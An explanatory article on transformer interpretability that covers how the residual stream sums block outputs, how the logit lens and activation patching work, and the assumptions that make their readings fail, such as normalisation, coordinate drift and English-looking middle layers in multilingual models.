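# The Logit Lens and the Residual Stream: What Interpretability Methods Assume About Transformers, and When Those Assumptions Fail

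## How a transformer builds its answer as a running sum

A transformer is the type of neural network that almost all current language models use, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers design its structure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody specifies what each number should do. Interpretability is the effort to find out what those numbers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "mechanistic interpretability" for the branch of the field that examines a model's internal computation and not only its outputs.

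Much of that branch relies on the fact that each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to an existing vector instead of replacing it. The final vector is therefore a sum, so one can ask which term raised which word's score, or stop partway and look at the subtotal. Whether the terms and subtotals mean what they appear to mean depends on assumptions that the architecture alone does not guarantee.

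### From text to scores

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model with freely downloadable weights, holds 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and retrieves a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b and 768 in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model on which researchers still run many experiments. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Most newer models instead handle position inside the attention computation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

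A stack of blocks processes these vectors, 12 blocks in GPT-2 Small and 36 in gpt-oss-120b. Every block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between token positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Some models have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each block. gpt-oss-120b has 128 in each block, and a small router selects four of them for each token.

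Before either part reads a vector, most current models normalise it, which means rescaling it by its own size. LayerNorm, the older variant, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $u$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift for each coordinate. RMSNorm, which gpt-oss uses, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square.

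After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which gives each vocabulary token a number called its logit. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_w = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. For example, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, report that after "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small assigns 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have". The logits differ by 3.1, so "has" is about $e^{3.1} \approx 22$ times as likely as "have".

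### The residual update

Write $h_l$ for the vector at one token position as it enters block $l$, and $F_l$ for everything the block computes, including its internal normalisation. (Through attention, $F_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation hides.) The update is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

The wiring that carries $h_l$ past the block so that the model can add it back is a residual connection, or skip connection. Starting from the embedding $h_1$ and applying the rule through all $L$ blocks gives

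$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} F_l(h_l).$$

The final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. Each block's output is the attention output plus the feed-forward output, and the attention output is a sum over heads.

Residual connections were introduced to make deep image-recognition networks easier to train, not easier to interpret. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that networks without these connections got worse as they got deeper. On the ImageNet benchmark, error rose from 27.94% with 18 layers to 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on its own training data, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, it could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had copied their input, but training did not find that solution. He and colleagues therefore had each group of layers learn only the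 change to its input, and added the input back afterwards. With this design, error fell from 27.88% at 18 layers to 25.03% at 34.

A few months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, unrolled the update into the sum above and named two conditions for it. The skip path must carry the vector unchanged, and no operation may act on the result after the addition. Their own earlier network broke the second condition because it set negative values to zero after each addition. If every skip path breaks the first condition by multiplying the vector by a factor $\lambda$, an early term is multiplied by $\lambda$ again at each skip path it passes through. In a 110-layer image classifier, skip paths that left the vector unchanged gave 6.61% error. Halving both the skip path and the layers' output gave 12.35%, and with only the skip path halved, the network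 failed to train properly.

Most current language models meet both conditions through pre-norm placement, which normalises only the copy of the running sum that each block reads. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum itself after each addition. GPT-2 moved to pre-norm, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) notes, and gpt-oss still uses it.

### A two-dimensional example

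A simple example model has two blocks, a two-dimensional vector and a vocabulary of two tokens, Paris and Rome. In $W_U$, Paris has the direction (1, 0) and Rome has (0, 1). The example ignores normalisation.

| Step | Vector added | Running sum | Leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | tie |
| Block 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | Rome |
| Block 2 | (3, −1) | (4, 2) | Paris |

The logits are 4 for Paris and 2 for Rome, so the model answers Paris with a probability of about 88%. Because multiplying by $W_U$ is linear, each logit is the sum of the contributions from the vector's parts. Paris's 4 is 1 + 0 + 3, and Rome's 2 is 1 + 2 − 1. Ferrando and colleagues write out this split for real models. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to the subtotal (1, 3), which gives "Rome".

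The numbers fit two accounts equally well. Block 1 may have raised the score for Rome and block 2 the score for Paris. Alternatively, the second coordinate could represent "the landmark is French" in the middle of this model. Block 1 would then add that fact, and block 2 would use it to add the answer in the direction that $W_U$ decodes as Paris, while removing part of what block 1 added. The sum is the same in both accounts, so only the way block 2 responds to different inputs could distinguish them.

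### What the sum leaves open

Anthropic's paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for the running vector. It described the vector as a communication channel that does no processing of its own; layers read from it by linear projection and write to it by addition. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and left normalisation out of their equations. They announced a follow-up paper to show that the framework stays at least partly relevant for much larger models.

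The same paper explains why the stream's coordinates have no fixed meaning. If you rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads or writes it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A direction gets its meaning from the matrices that write and read it, and $W_U$ reads only the final vector. A middle block therefore need not store "Paris" in the direction that $W_U$ translates as "Paris". The additions do keep neighbouring layers close. In the Llama and Qwen models that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured, the stream vectors of adjacent layers often had a cosine similarity near 1, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction. This is only weak evidence for shared meaning, because the paper attributes the closeness to a known tendency of transformer vectors to point in similar directions whatever their content.

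A block can erase what an earlier block wrote by adding its negative, as block 2 partly does in the example. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some feed-forward neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, as would be expected of neurons that delete what they read. A plausible reason for deleting information is that the stream has limited room. A feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

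*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between a block's output and the stream. It interprets values near zero as new content, negative values as erasure and positive values as amplification. The measure suggests that blocks do more than append, though a single cosine cannot show which content was erased. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a compatible result. It compares sixteen language models with a reference case in which every update points in a new direction. By its measure, the stream changed more slowly with depth than the reference in fifteen of the models, largely because the updates of different layers were correlated.

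In a standard transformer, an early feed-forward layer can affect a later one only through the residual stream. But each token position has its own stream, and attention copies information between them, so information that determines the next word may remain at another position until late in the computation. Other designs use different connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), for example, studies a model with several parallel residual streams.

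### The assumptions behind the methods

Methods that look inside a transformer draw on some or all of the following assumptions.

- Additivity: the final vector is the plain sum of what the components wrote. Pre-norm models with clean skip paths satisfy this by construction.
- Shared coordinates: a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, identifies this as the assumption behind the logit lens.
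- Harmless normalisation: leaving out the rescaling steps, or treating them as constants, does not change the conclusion.
- Direct effects standing for total effects: a component's own term in the sum is a fair measure of how much the component matters.
- One stream: a single vector per position carries everything that passes from layer to layer.
- Differentiability: a small change to an internal vector has a small effect on the output, which derivatives can predict. A router that picks four experts out of 128 makes a discrete choice, and at the point where the choice flips no derivative describes the jump.

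Normalisation is the easiest to overlook. Both Barez and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues drop it from their formulas to keep the additive picture clear. Elhage and colleagues justify this by noting that subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are fixed operations, which one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. Division by the vector's size cannot be folded in, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. What a component adds to a logit therefore depends on what all the others wrote. In the Paris and Rome example, RMSNorm would divide (4, 2) by about 3.16. Paris would still lead, but its probability would drop from 88% to 65%, and block 1's contribution to Rome's logit would shrink from 2 to 0.63. If block 2 had written nothing, the divisor would have been 2.24 and the same contribution 0.89.

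For some purposes, normalising the residual stream's vectors makes little difference. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports on probes trained to recover the grammatical links in a sentence from GPT-2's stream. The best probe recovered 77.6% of the links from the raw vectors and 77.4% from normalised ones. Larger gaps appeared only in the deepest layers, where the raw vectors grow sharply.

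Direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. Suppose block 2 in the example wrote (3, −1) only because it read block 1's output, and would otherwise have written nothing. Block 1's own term, (0, 2), has the direct effect of cutting Paris's lead by 2. But without block 1 the model would end at (1, 1), a tie, so block 1's total effect is to raise Paris's lead from 0 to 2.

### Ablation and activation patching

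To find a total effect, researchers have to change something inside the model and let the rest of the computation run. In an ablation, they replace one component's output with a neutral value and measure how much the model's performance drops. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, which is commonly zero, the component's average output, or its output on another, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or enter states that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that harms the model least. They tested this method on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store,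 Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, their constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zeroing caused and 33.0% of the loss from using the average, so most of the component's apparent importance under those two methods came from the replacement value.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one vector with the saved copy, and checks how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris. The prompts share their grammar and topic, so a shift suggests that the model handles the landmark's identity at the patched location.

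Copying a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the intact vector is necessary. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting one has no visible effect, even though both are involved. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of removing one, so ablation would detect only about 30%.

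Researchers usually judge a lens or an attribution score by these interventions, but the interventions also need checking. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the performance metric and the reference data, choices that many papers leave implicit. It also cites work in which patching part of a vector changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use for the task. As a control, the paper perturbs the same place by the same amount and counts only the effect that exceeds what any disturbance of that size would cause.

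## Reading a middle layer with the output matrix: the logit lens

The logit lens treats a subtotal of the running sum as if it were the total. It takes the stream vector at one layer and one token position and puts it through the model's own last steps:

1. Record $h_l$, the vector that enters block $l$.
2. Apply the final normalisation, with the scale and shift that the model learned for its output.
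3. Multiply by $W_U$ to get one logit per vocabulary token.
4. Apply softmax and rank the tokens by probability.

In one line, with $\mathrm{LN}_f$ for the final normalisation,

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(h_l)\big).$$

The model's actual prediction is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)\Big).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the formulas for the lens and the model's output differ only in the sum of later updates, which the lens sets to zero. The lens therefore computes what the model would output if block $l$ and every block after it added nothing at that position. After the last block, no updates remain, so the reading equals the model's prediction. The method needs no training. Repeating it for every layer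 and position gives a grid of words, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap.

Setting the later updates to zero zero-ablates all the later blocks at once, so the usual objection to zero ablation applies. If those blocks write a vector whose average is far from zero, the final normalisation and $W_U$ were trained with that average present. Belrose and colleagues warn that a vector without it may give nonsensical readings.

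Leaving out step 2, as Barez and colleagues do in their formula, changes the probabilities. It can also change how the tokens rank, because of the learned scale and shift.

### What the reading "Rome" means

In the two-token example, the stream holds (1, 3) after block 1. The lens gives Rome a logit of 3 and Paris a logit of 1, so Rome has a probability of 88%, or 71% with RMSNorm. Block 2 then adds (3, −1), and the model outputs Paris.

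The reading correctly describes a shortened model, because the model would answer Rome if block 2 were deleted. Whether "Rome" also describes block 1's contribution depends on how block 2 responds to block 1's output. Suppose block 2 writes (3, −1) whatever it receives. Then block 1 did push towards Rome, and removing its output leaves a final vector of (4, 0), which raises Paris from 88% to 98%. Now suppose the second coordinate stands for "the landmark is French" and block 2 responds to it. Removing block 1's output then leaves a tie, and Paris falls to 50%. The lens returns "Rome" in both cases, although in the second case the model answers Paris because of the content the lens labels "Rome".

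### The first results on GPT-2

The method comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 blocks and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the lens decodes the first vector as roughly the input token and the last as the prediction. Nostalgebraist wanted to know what the vectors in between would decode to.

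The main test passage was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right general kind, and the layers after those gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" partway through the layers, and the model's final prediction was a comma (the actual next word is "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction usually ranked high. These results come from plots of a few passages and were not averaged over a larger body of text.

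How quickly the input token seems to disappear depends on how the change is measured. nostalgebraist had expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. Instead, after a single block the reading was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, but it is not a true distance because its value depends on which distribution one starts from. Commenters pointed this out, and when nostalgebraist measured from the input's side, the jump was much smaller. Many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of 50,257, far higher than a discarded token would be expected to rank.

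A word's absence from the top of the lens's ranking is weak evidence that the model has lost it. In one example, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say", so GPT-2 had to supply "plasma" again. It did, but the lens ranked the word first at that position only in the very last layers. GPT-2 must have kept the word somewhere in order to copy it. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the lens kept ranking it unusually high, which suggests that the word stayed there until attention copied it to the later position.

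In a 2021 follow-up notebook, nostalgebraist tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo. The plain lens failed on GPT-Neo. A variant that keeps the model's last block worked better, though Belrose and colleagues judged it only partly successful on that model.

### Why an unfinished sum is readable at all

The architecture does not guarantee any of this, because a model that rotated its coordinates from layer to layer could give the same outputs while the lens returned gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not do so. First, a residual connection passes the vector on unchanged unless a block learns to alter it, so neighbouring layers tend to keep the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. For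 example, ten weights of size 0.1 together add a tenth as much penalty as one weight of size 1.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) had already made a more formal argument about image classifiers in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, when the output layer reads $h$ directly. If block $j$ makes a small update, then to a first approximation

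$$\mathcal{L}\big(h_j + F_j(h_j)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_j) + F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

Applying this to every block from $l$ onwards gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{L+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L} F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

Training minimises the left side. The first term on the right is the loss of the logit lens at layer $l$. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training can reduce the total by making each product negative, which means that each block moves the vector partly against the gradient. If all the blocks do this, the lens's predictions should improve from layer to layer, which is the iterative-inference view of residual networks.

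The approximation drops terms that depend on the square of the update, so it holds only when updates are small. Even then, training lowers the sum without requiring every block's term to be negative. A block may write something that leaves the immediate reading unchanged and helps only when a later block uses it.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers. The average cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative in every block, and most negative in the higher ones. In two of the networks, however, the first blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined accuracy. The idea of small steps therefore describes the later blocks better than the early ones.

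Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 blocks, using about 16 million tokens of text. They treated all the positions in a text as one long vector, with over eight million dimensions. In every block, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, but that is far more than chance would produce, since only 5% of pairs of random vectors of that length had a cosine below −0.0006. The researchers also deleted one block at a time and found that only the first was crucial, which fits the idea that neighbouring blocks work in similar coordinates.

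At a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The updates reliably lower the loss, but nearly all of what the blocks write lies in other directions. The argument gives no reason to expect $W_U$ to decode that part correctly.

### Do harder problems take more layers?

Because the lens gives a reading at each layer, researchers can use it to estimate how much of its depth a model needs for a task. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories in which each sentence states one relation. One two-step story introduces Michael's son John and John's sister Elizabeth, then stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael, "daughter". The answer is always one of 14 single-token words. The stories needed between 2 and 10 steps, with 100 test stories for each length. The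 models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

In all of them, the lens began to give family words high probability around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task.

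The lens often became less accurate in the last layers. On 10-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy in the middle of the network but fell to 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that formatting partly caused the drop, since they did not use the chat format on which the model was trained. If so, the lens revealed an answer that the model had computed but did not output.

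An earlier study, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Its measures of depth use, which include the logit lens, barely changed between everyday text completion, grade-school mathematics and competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning also used no more of their depth than the models they were built from. Curth and colleagues attribute the disagreement to loosely defined difficulty and to averaging over many answer tokens. The second explanation is plausible because most tokens in a written solution are easy even when the problem is hard, so an average over all of them could hide extra computation on the few hard ones. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that function words and punctuation become predictable at much shallower layers than nouns and verbs.

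Curth and colleagues used patching as well as the lens. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original vector at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed relation moved to other positions at earlier layers. They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, but the models lost their general ability with language. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept that ability, and the lens showed answers at similar depths for every story length. But patching showed that even these models used more layers to move information between positions when the stories were longer.

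The layer at which an answer becomes readable is a poor basis for comparing different models. Curth and colleagues found that this layer varied considerably between model families with similar architectures, which they attribute to differences in how closely training keeps the stream aligned with the output matrix. An answer that becomes readable late may therefore have been computed late, or it may have been computed earlier and only translated into output coordinates late. Comparing easy and hard stories within one model largely avoids this problem.

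### The layer at which a model commits

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the point at which a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets, reduced each question to four options, and used the lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer. They defined the hard decision layer as the one where the model's final answer makes its largest average jump in rank.

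| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The accuracies are for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Each model's layer was the same across datasets, except on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. In Qwen and Llama, the layer did not change when the questions had three or five options, and further training changed it only for Llama on SuperGPQA, where it returned to 18.

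The word "commitment" fits Qwen well, but in Llama and Granite a good part of the final accuracy arrived later. The result also depended on the labels. When the options had Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy on another dataset was 57% after layer 25 and 77% at the output. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that they tracked only the exact labels and not other forms such as "b" or "second", so their experiment locates the layer where the chosen label becomes readable. The model might determine the content of the answer earlier and attach the letter afterwards.

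Gupta and colleagues tested a related claim by intervention. Using a trained variant of the lens on Pythia 6.9B, they found that the valid options rise to the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the network and compete with each other in the second half. They then took the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and pasted it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. The switch occurred near the layer the lens had indicated. This confirms when the set of possible answers becomes fixed, but not when the model picks one.

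Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked a similar question about written reasoning. They had Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open chat model from Google, answer questions step by step, and checked its residual stream before it had written any reasoning. The correct answer was already the top word somewhere in the stream for 89–92% of simple retrieval questions and 39–63% of questions that needed several steps, while wrong alternatives appeared at most 5% of the time. For puzzles about putting things in order, the answer appeared only as the model wrote its final steps. Finding an answer early does not prove that the written reasoning had no effect on it. Testing that would require changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed.

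### Present, guessed or used

A word in a lens table can support three claims: that the vector contains information about the word, that the word is the model's current guess, or that later layers use this content. The logit lens directly measures only the second, where "current guess" means what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Tests of the three claims can also point to different layers for the same content. In an experiment on emotional tone with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that a trained classifier's accuracy levelled off at layer 20, while the emotion word typically entered the lens's top 50 at layer 23. Adding a vector to push the model towards the emotion worked best at layer 19. At layer 27, where the classifier was most accurate, this worked no better than adding a random vector.

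Information about a model's final prediction can be present many layers before the logit lens reveals it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared the logit lens with a version that learns a correction for each layer, using eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At layer 1, the corrected lens already ranked the model's final choice first at about 28–33% of positions, while the logit lens did so at about 1% in the early layers. Through the long middle stretch of layers, the figures were about 56% for the corrected lens and 3–10% for the logit lens. The logit lens reached 30–50% only in roughly the last fifth of the network. The early convergence that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2 therefore does not carry over to these models. Some of the corrected lens's early success may come from its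 own training, since it can learn which word commonly follows the current one, whether or not the model has made that prediction at that layer.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) uses separate scores for the information a trained probe can decode from the stream and the information $W_U$ exposes. The paper calls the second "used information", but the name is misleading for a middle layer, because the model applies $W_U$ only at the end.

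Testing whether the model uses what a lens reads requires an intervention. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and read its stream with a related lens that a later section describes. "Texas" was readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the final position, just before "Austin" appeared there. When they replaced Texas with California at "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento" with 89% probability. Across their set of such questions, edits at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The state was just as readable at the final position, but the model did not use it there.

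They also tested the logit lens's own directions, the rows of $W_U$. Adding the row for another country's capital at the final position made that capital the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 7 of 34 onwards, provided the added vector was as long as the one already there. The skip connections carry such an addition to the output almost unchanged. Using these directions to change the country the model reasons from rarely worked. Replacing the direction for one country's name with another's at the country's own token, for instance France's with Japan's, produced the new capital for at most 6% of pairs. Copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other country succeeded for 99%, so the layers above use the country information at that position, but not along the direction that $W_U$ assigns to the country's name.

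## When middle layers use other coordinates: failures of the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens relies on layers sharing the same coordinates. Residual connections make this more likely but do not guarantee it, because a single block can change the coordinates of the whole stream by adding the right vector.

### A block that swaps the coordinates

Suppose a block computes $F(x) = (R - I)x$, where $R$ is any square matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Adding the result to the stream gives

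$$x + (R - I)x = Rx.$$

The block only added something, yet the stream now holds $Rx$ in place of $x$.

In the Paris and Rome example, let block 2 use the matrix that swaps the two coordinates:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (R - I)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After block 1 the stream holds (1, 3), which the logit lens decodes as Rome with a probability of 88%. Block 2 adds (2, −2), the stream becomes (3, 1), and the model outputs Paris with a probability of 88%. On every input, the model outputs the city that had the lower probability under the lens after block 1. The stream after block 1 still contains all the information, and anyone who knew $R$ could read it without error.

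This is still possible in a real block, which normalises its input and applies a nonlinear function. Two neurons can together compute a linear function, since $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$. If the stream's vectors all have about the same length, the weights can also compensate for the normalisation.

Coordinates can change too gradually to notice between neighbouring layers. If each of 30 blocks turns the stream by 3°, each update is only about 5% as long as the vector, and adjacent layers have a cosine similarity of 0.999. The turns add up to 90°, so a vector that started in the direction for Rome can end in the direction for Paris. The high similarity between adjacent layers in Llama and Qwen models therefore doesn't guarantee that their middle layers share coordinates with the output.

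A model may even benefit from keeping intermediate results out of the directions that $W_U$ decodes. Skip connections would carry any results written in those directions to the output, where they would raise the scores of tokens the model should not produce, unless a later block erased them.

### Models on which the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues documented failures of the logit lens in several open models. When they gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the opening of the original transformer paper's abstract, even the variant of the lens that keeps the model's last block produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model, and Meta's OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This may correctly indicate that the stream still contains the input word, but it is not a prediction of the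 next one. The lens thus extracts different kinds of information from different models, and sometimes from different layers of the same model.

A subtler fault of the logit lens is bias towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large body of text, and compared these averages with those of the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits. Between the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, it is only 0.0068 bits.

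The lens's bias matters if we interpret its readings across layers as a model updating its beliefs. A rational reasoner's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict. But if the lens gives a word too little probability on average at a certain layer, an observer can predict that later layers will raise it, whatever the text is. Part of the change between layers then corrects the lens's bias.

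Belrose and colleagues also measured how the stream's statistics change with depth by computing its covariance matrix at each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. At layer 4, two coordinates with extremely high variance appeared and dominated the matrix. Such outliers can distort a lens reading because a very large coordinate increases the divisor in the normalisation step, which shrinks the contribution of all the others.

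With the two outliers removed, the covariance matrices of layers farther apart were still steadily less alike. In several models, the final layer's matrix also differed sharply from those just before it. Belrose and colleagues call the underlying change representational drift, meaning that different layers represent the same feature differently. Covariance is only indirect evidence of drift, because the matrix also changes when blocks add content in unused directions without moving the old content.

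### English words in the middle of multilingual models

The best-known dispute over logit lens readings concerns language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives the French "fleur", so the next token should be 花, the Chinese for "flower". They picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of both versions directly from the lens.

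On translation and on a fill-in-the-blank task, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability then overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

A popular interpretation is that such models process text in English and translate at the end. Wendler and colleagues preferred the interpretation that the middle layers use an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. The lens can't distinguish between these accounts because it maps every vector to vocabulary tokens, even when the vector represents no word in any language.

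The logit lens can show an English word in the middle layers even if no block wrote one. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept of a flower and the second an instruction to write in Chinese. Suppose also that $W_U$ gives "flower" the direction (2, 0) and 花 the direction (1, 2). A middle-layer vector that holds only the concept, (1, 0), produces logits of 2 for "flower" and 1 for 花. When a later block adds the instruction, (0, 1), the logits become 2 and 3. The lens shows English and then Chinese, although the model went directly from the concept to the Chinese word.

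Activation patching avoids this problem because it does not use $W_U$ in the middle layers. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the end of a prompt that asks for the Italian word for "book" and pasted it into a prompt that asks for the Chinese word for "lemon". When they pasted it at layers 0 to 11 of Llama-2 7B, the model still gave "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16, it gave "lemon" in Italian, and from layer 17 onwards, "book" in Italian. So the output language is fixed at that position before the concept is, and researchers can change the language without changing the concept.

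In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors for the word to be translated with their average over prompts in several languages. Translation improved, and the result held in six other models. This is good evidence that the languages share a code for concepts, because averaging separate codes should have produced an unusable mixture. But it does not show that the shared code is neutral, since one biased towards English would also survive averaging.

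Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found causal evidence for an English signal. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and pasted the last vector of the successful prompt into the failing one. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, when the successful translation was into English, the patch had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English, whether the pasted vector came from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average over many. The vector therefore carried a general signal for English rather than the sentence's content.

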